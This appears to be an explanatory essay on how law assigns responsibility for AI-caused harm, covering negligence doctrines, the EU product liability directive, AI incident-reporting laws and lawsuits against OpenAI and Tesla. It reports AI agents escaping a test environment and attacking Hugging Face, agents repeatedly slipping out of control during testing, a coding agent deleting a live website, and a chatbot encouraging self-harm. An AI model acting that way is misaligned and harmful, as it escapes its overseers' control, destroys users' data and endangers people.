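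Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. If Amazon is right, the deletion may have removed an error from a draft, but it may also have removed an embarrassing fact. An incident record that kept every version, with a reason for each change, would let a later investigator tell which it did.

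### Should whoever deployed the system answer for it?

*Role-based responsibility* is one way to remove the reward for poor records. It requires whoever deployed a system to explain its failures and repair the harm, without waiting for proof of the cause. IMDA's guidance on agents is similar. These duties fall on the deployer because it chose to accept the risk, usually benefits from the system and can switch it off. Losing the logs would not free it from them, and it would have a reason to demand good records from its suppliers so that it could recover its costs from them.

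If a deployer could not have foreseen or controlled a fault, requiring it to repair the harm is much easier to defend than blaming it. A small clinic that buys a scheduling agent, for example, has no influence over how another company trained the model. A restaurant that serves lettuce contaminated at a farm can owe its customers a refund and an explanation without having done anything shameful. Likewise, the clinic should be able to repair the harm and still say honestly that it took reasonable care. If investigators later find that the model's developer hid a known defect, the clinic should be able to pass the cost on to the developer.

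Fairness also depends on how much choice the deployer had. Nolan describes how Claude Code erased a live website, including years of course data, while an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using it to update the site. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Claude Code lets users require approval before it acts, and Grigorev said he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it handle the changes from start to finish. He had a choice about the risk, so it seems fair to expect him to answer for the result. A nurse whose hospital requires her to use an agent does not have that choice, so the hospital should answer instead.

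The rule has gaps. It gives little help to a deployer who is also the victim, as Grigorev was. A supplier may keep poor records if it knows the deployer will always pay, so suppliers should also be required to keep and share evidence. And if an anonymous person downloads an open-weight model and uses it to harm someone, that person may be the deployer in principle, but there may be no way to contact them.

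People can also accept responsibility voluntarily. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* defends the idea that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by AI simply by saying so, much as they can give consent by saying so, even after the harm has occurred. Anthropic did something like this when it said it would approach the fixes for its cybersecurity incidents as if it alone were responsible. Such a statement is useful because others then know whom to question. But it is easy to make, so it should count for little unless the company then answers the questions and pays for the repairs.

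Within a company, role-based responsibility can bring back both the problem of many hands and the moral crumple zone. A committee may approve an agent that one team configures and another runs, and the company may then name a junior employee as the agent's "owner" because her signature is on the form. To avoid this, the company should give the role to someone with the authority to stop the agent, the budget to fix it and access to its records. If no such person exists, the executives who approved the agent should also answer for that absence.

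## How do courts and regulators act when causation cannot be proved?

If no company accepts responsibility for a harm, the injured person can sue, but she usually has to prove who caused it. Long before computers, judges developed several ways to decide cases without that proof, and legislators have added more. Regulators can often penalise a company for unsafe conduct, or for failing to report an incident, without proving that the company caused any particular injury.

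### The ordinary burden of proof

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her harm. In English and American civil courts, she must normally show that each of these is more likely than not.

Suppose a health app calculates twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and a man who follows it ends up in hospital. The app's maker built it on one company's model, licensed a drug database from a second and rents servers from a third. An expert is certain that exactly one of the four companies was careless, but the records fit all four equally well. The probability that any particular company was at fault is therefore 25%, which is too low for the man to win against any of them, even though one of them certainly harmed him.

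Statistics sometimes help. In the earlier test of the refund agents, new instructions raised the number of wrong payments from 20 to 50 in 1,000 requests, so they caused at least 60% of the 50. In general, a change that multiplies a risk by R accounts for at least

1 − 1/R

of the failures, which is more than half once the risk has more than doubled. Some American courts use this threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applied it to families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The threshold gives crude results. The shop might recover all 50 payments from whoever wrote the instructions, even though up to 20 could have gone wrong anyway. With 39 wrong payments it would probably recover nothing, even though the instructions would have caused at least 19 of them.

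Courts are more flexible when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire blamed on the railway may have merged with another before it burned the claimant's property. Minnesota's supreme court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage. Under that rule, the suppliers of two out-of-date refund policies could not avoid liability by blaming each other. But the rule only helps a claimant who can show what each supplier contributed.

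### Inferring a fault from the accident

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. The man did not know what anyone inside had done. The judges treated the accident itself as evidence of negligence, because barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them carefully. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Traditionally, it applies only if the defendant also controlled whatever caused the harm.

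AI systems fit both requirements badly. Language models make mistakes even when their developers take great care, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that anyone was careless. Control is also divided, as it was among the health app's four companies. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's supreme court relaxed the control requirement for a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court let him use the inference against all of them, since otherwise they could have defeated his claim by keeping quiet. Judges have seldom extended *Ybarra* much further. The people in the operating theatre probably knew something about what had happened, whereas all four companies may honestly not know.

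Product cases have a similar rule, under which a jury may infer a defect from a malfunction. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford in August over a Mustang that exploded in 2017, even though someone had modified the car. Courts are more careful about inferring that a person was negligent. In November, according to Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*, another Florida panel ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike had tipped over and injured his passenger. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist proved otherwise.

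### Several possible wrongdoers

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly in the direction of a third, and one pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each hunter was 50% likely to have fired it, so neither would have been liable under the ordinary rule, which requires a probability above 50%. California's supreme court shifted the burden of proof, making each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his.

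Shifting the burden of proof would help the customer whose files were deleted by one of a company's two agents, if the agents came from different suppliers and both suppliers had carelessly left out a confirmation step. It would not help the man with the health app, because only one of the four companies in his case had been careless, whereas both hunters had been. Shifting the burden there would force three careful companies to prove their innocence.

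In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each was liable for damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 10% of the market would pay 10% of the damages. It might pay people who had taken another company's pills, but over many cases it would pay for roughly the amount of harm it had caused.

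Dividing damages by market share makes sense only if the products are equally dangerous. DES pills were nearly identical, but the UK institute's simulated exercises showed that AI models differ a great deal in how often they fail, so the rule would make little sense for their makers. It fits better when several hosting companies serve the same open-weight model with the same defect, though even then a customer can usually tell whose service she used and so wouldn't need the rule.

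*Joint and several liability* determines who pays once a court has found several parties liable. The claimant can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can then ask the others to contribute. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman's fiancé rammed her car on a Disney ride. The jury found him 85% at fault, her 14% and Disney 1%, and Disney had to pay 86% of the damages. The rule protects victims when one wrongdoer has no money, but it also encourages them to look for a rich defendant with a small share of the fault. Florida has since abolished it for most negligence cases.

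### Strict liability and lost evidence

A claimant does not have to prove carelessness if the law makes the defendant strictly liable. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit a man on the head, and California's supreme court held that a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product however careful it was. The claimant still has to prove the defect and that it caused the injury. American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had killed himself go ahead with product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

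Courts can also penalise a party that loses or hides evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. Nobody could say what the stones were worth, so the judge told the jury that, unless the goldsmith produced them, it should assume they were the finest that would fit the setting.

Modern American rules are more lenient. A company has to preserve records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses electronic records after that, a federal judge can order steps to make up for the loss. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. A company that routinely deletes its AI agents' logs after 30 days usually faces no penalty if the first complaint arrives on day 40.

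People who expect a dispute tell the other side early to preserve evidence. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to keep everything connected with its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, including records of other services the agents had used. If a company refuses to produce records it has, a court can in extreme cases decide the lawsuit against it. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family whose daughter died in a crash has asked a Florida court to do this to Tesla because the company allegedly refused to hand over tests of impacts to the underside of its cars.

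### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines several of these tools and explicitly applies them to software. It covers products that companies first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial later change can bring one under the new rules, even if the change comes from an AI system's continued learning. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied commercially.

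The man with the health app first has to present enough evidence to make his claim plausible, perhaps a screenshot of the dose and his hospital records. The court can then order the app's maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, in a form he can understand, while protecting the maker's trade secrets. He still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the court must presume some of these in the following situations. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

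| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of these is likely |

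The last row matters most for AI. In the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, the European Union gives having to explain "the inner workings of an AI system" as an example of what can make a causal link difficult to prove. The claimant does not have to explain what makes the system hard to understand, since requiring that would defeat the rule's purpose. How much the rule helps depends on the country. According to the recitals, national law often demands a high degree of probability. In countries where it does, such as Germany, the "likely" standard meaningfully reduces what the claimant must prove. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the change there may be small.

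The directive may help him more by changing whom he can sue. A manufacturer is liable for any defective component that it built into its product or allowed others to connect to it. If the man can show that something in the app was defective, he doesn't have to say whether it was the model, the database or the servers. He then has one strong claim against the app's maker instead of four 25% chances. If he also sues the maker of the faulty component, the two are jointly and severally liable. A company that has paid can seek repayment from others that are liable, unless it waived that right in a contract with a small software supplier. No contract can limit its liability to the man. The companies, which have better access to the evidence than he does, therefore have to argue among themselves about the cause.

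He may still face the argument that the app merely gave him information. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An app that calculates a dose seems different, because the calculation is what the software is for. A general chatbot that repeats bad advice from a website is a harder case.

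Many failures described so far fall outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. PocketOS could not claim for its deleted database, and a customer could not claim for a wrongly refused refund. They would have to rely on contracts or ordinary negligence law.

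A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software or updates that it still controlled. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence, like the moral excuse for an unforeseen failure, gets weaker once researchers have published work describing the danger.

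National parliaments have to turn the directive into law by 9 December. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no visible progress. Delays matter because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

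The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will, except for genetic engineering. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects that court decisions will take some time to clarify how the rules work, because the rules cover only new products.

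In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. The Commission argued that the complexity and opacity of AI could make it "difficult or prohibitively expensive" for victims to identify and prove who was liable, and the Council of the European Union (2024) kept that wording in its working text. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The think tank cep pointed out that the proposal left the definitions of fault and causality to national law and excluded systems that only gave people information for a decision. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal mostly affects people who want to sue a company that used an AI system, such as a bank whose purchased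 model wrongly rejected them, rather than the company that made it.

### Logging and reporting

Regulators can require that evidence be collected before anyone is hurt. Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys.

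The delay also weakens the new liability rules. Under the directive's recitals, missing logs are a reason to presume a defect only where the law requires logging. Until the AI Act's logging duties apply, a company can often sell an AI system that keeps no useful logs without triggering that presumption.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The amendment postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself, so the article probably won't matter much until those rules apply. American states instead regulate the developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers article *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

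| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Causal link required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | A reasonable likelihood that the system led to the incident |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes for the kinds that involve harm; none for deception |
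| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | Similar to California's |

These laws all let a company report an incident before it can explain why its system failed. California requires a short, plain description of the incident. The EU accepts an incomplete first report, but before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is sensible because engineers naturally want to repair a faulty system at once, which can destroy the evidence.

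Requiring harm still leaves a large gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so California's law may not have covered the break-in unless it counted as deceiving OpenAI. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These audits may find some problems that no incident report would reveal.

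### The states' cases against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. The state is seeking court orders, repayment of profits and, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

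This approach avoids the hardest causal question, which is why the agents attacked. To show that OpenAI made misleading statements, the state has to prove what the company said and what it knew. For the nuisance claim, the state must connect OpenAI's conduct to the danger, but the company's decision to remove safeguards and run the tests is much easier to prove than a model's motive.

The complaint describes the models as unpredictable and the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions can be true, because foreseeability in law generally depends on whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, and OpenAI did not have to foresee which company its agents would attack. The state also blames a culture that put growth before safety, but it will be harder to prove that this caused the attack, since a cautious company might have made the same mistake with its package server.

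The number of similar incidents could matter more. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If many of the 80 incidents happened before July, OpenAI would find it difficult to call the attack a surprise. The state says it can't give the full picture because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction.

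OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. Incidents at other labs suggest that the problem is common, but that is a weak defence for a company that knew about the risk and ran the tests anyway.

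Eight other states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had parental controls and other protections for young users. Proving that a conversation caused a suicide would be very difficult, since the person may have been ill for years and nobody can repeat the conversation. The states rely on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety, so they can seek penalties without proving the cause of every death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that states used the same approach to win $942 million from Meta.

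Florida, which had sued in June, took on more of the burden of proving causation. Its ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. A court may therefore have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state also seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

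British Columbia's case depends on its claim that OpenAI did not report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A court applying the but-for test would have to ask what the police would have done with a report, and whether that would have stopped the attack. The court could not determine this from logs, although records of how the police handled similar warnings would help.

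### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, finding Tesla 33% responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek, reports that Tesla must pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

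Tesla had argued that McGee was solely to blame, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. He was plainly a but-for cause, since an attentive driver would have stopped. The claimants argued that Autopilot was one too, because Tesla allowed people to use it on roads it wasn't designed for and marketed it in a way that encouraged them to trust it. The 33% is the jurors' judgment of Tesla's share of the fault. Unlike a Shapley share, it does not come from a formula, and another jury could reasonably have chosen 20% or 50%. Tesla owed only that share of the compensation of about $129 million, because Florida no longer makes one wrongdoer pay for the rest. Under the old Disney rule, it could have owed the full amount.

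Much of the evidence about what the car had detected came from data that Tesla had said it could not find. The Washington Post reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (2025) that an expert for the claimants recovered the data from the car's computer. The data showed that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not hidden anything. Without the data, the jurors would have known far less about the car's behaviour than about McGee's, which he admitted.

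The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. Basing the limit on Tesla's own share of the compensation would reduce the total to about $172 million, while basing it on the full $129 million would leave the award unchanged.

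### Do presumptions punish careful companies?

Industry groups made a similar complaint about the EU's presumptions. They argue that a careful company could have to pay because its technology is complicated, even if its product was not at fault. The company may also be unable to rebut the presumption, because it can't always explain a model's answer any better than the claimant can. If careful and careless companies pay alike, companies gain nothing by being careful, and small ones may leave the market.

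Defenders of a presumption against the manufacturer usually reply that the manufacturer holds the evidence. It chose what to log, it can run tests, and it knows how it trained or configured the system. Records can also clear a company. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A company with good records can therefore rebut the presumption more easily, which gives other companies a reason to improve theirs.

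This reply works well for the health app if the dispute is about which dose it displayed, because its maker could easily have logged every dose. It is weaker if everyone agrees that the dose was wrong and the maker would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect. Justice Roger Traynor made a better argument for such cases in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), after a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. A manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, while an injury can ruin the person who suffers it. That justifies making a careful company pay compensation, but punitive damages should require evidence that the company did something wrong.
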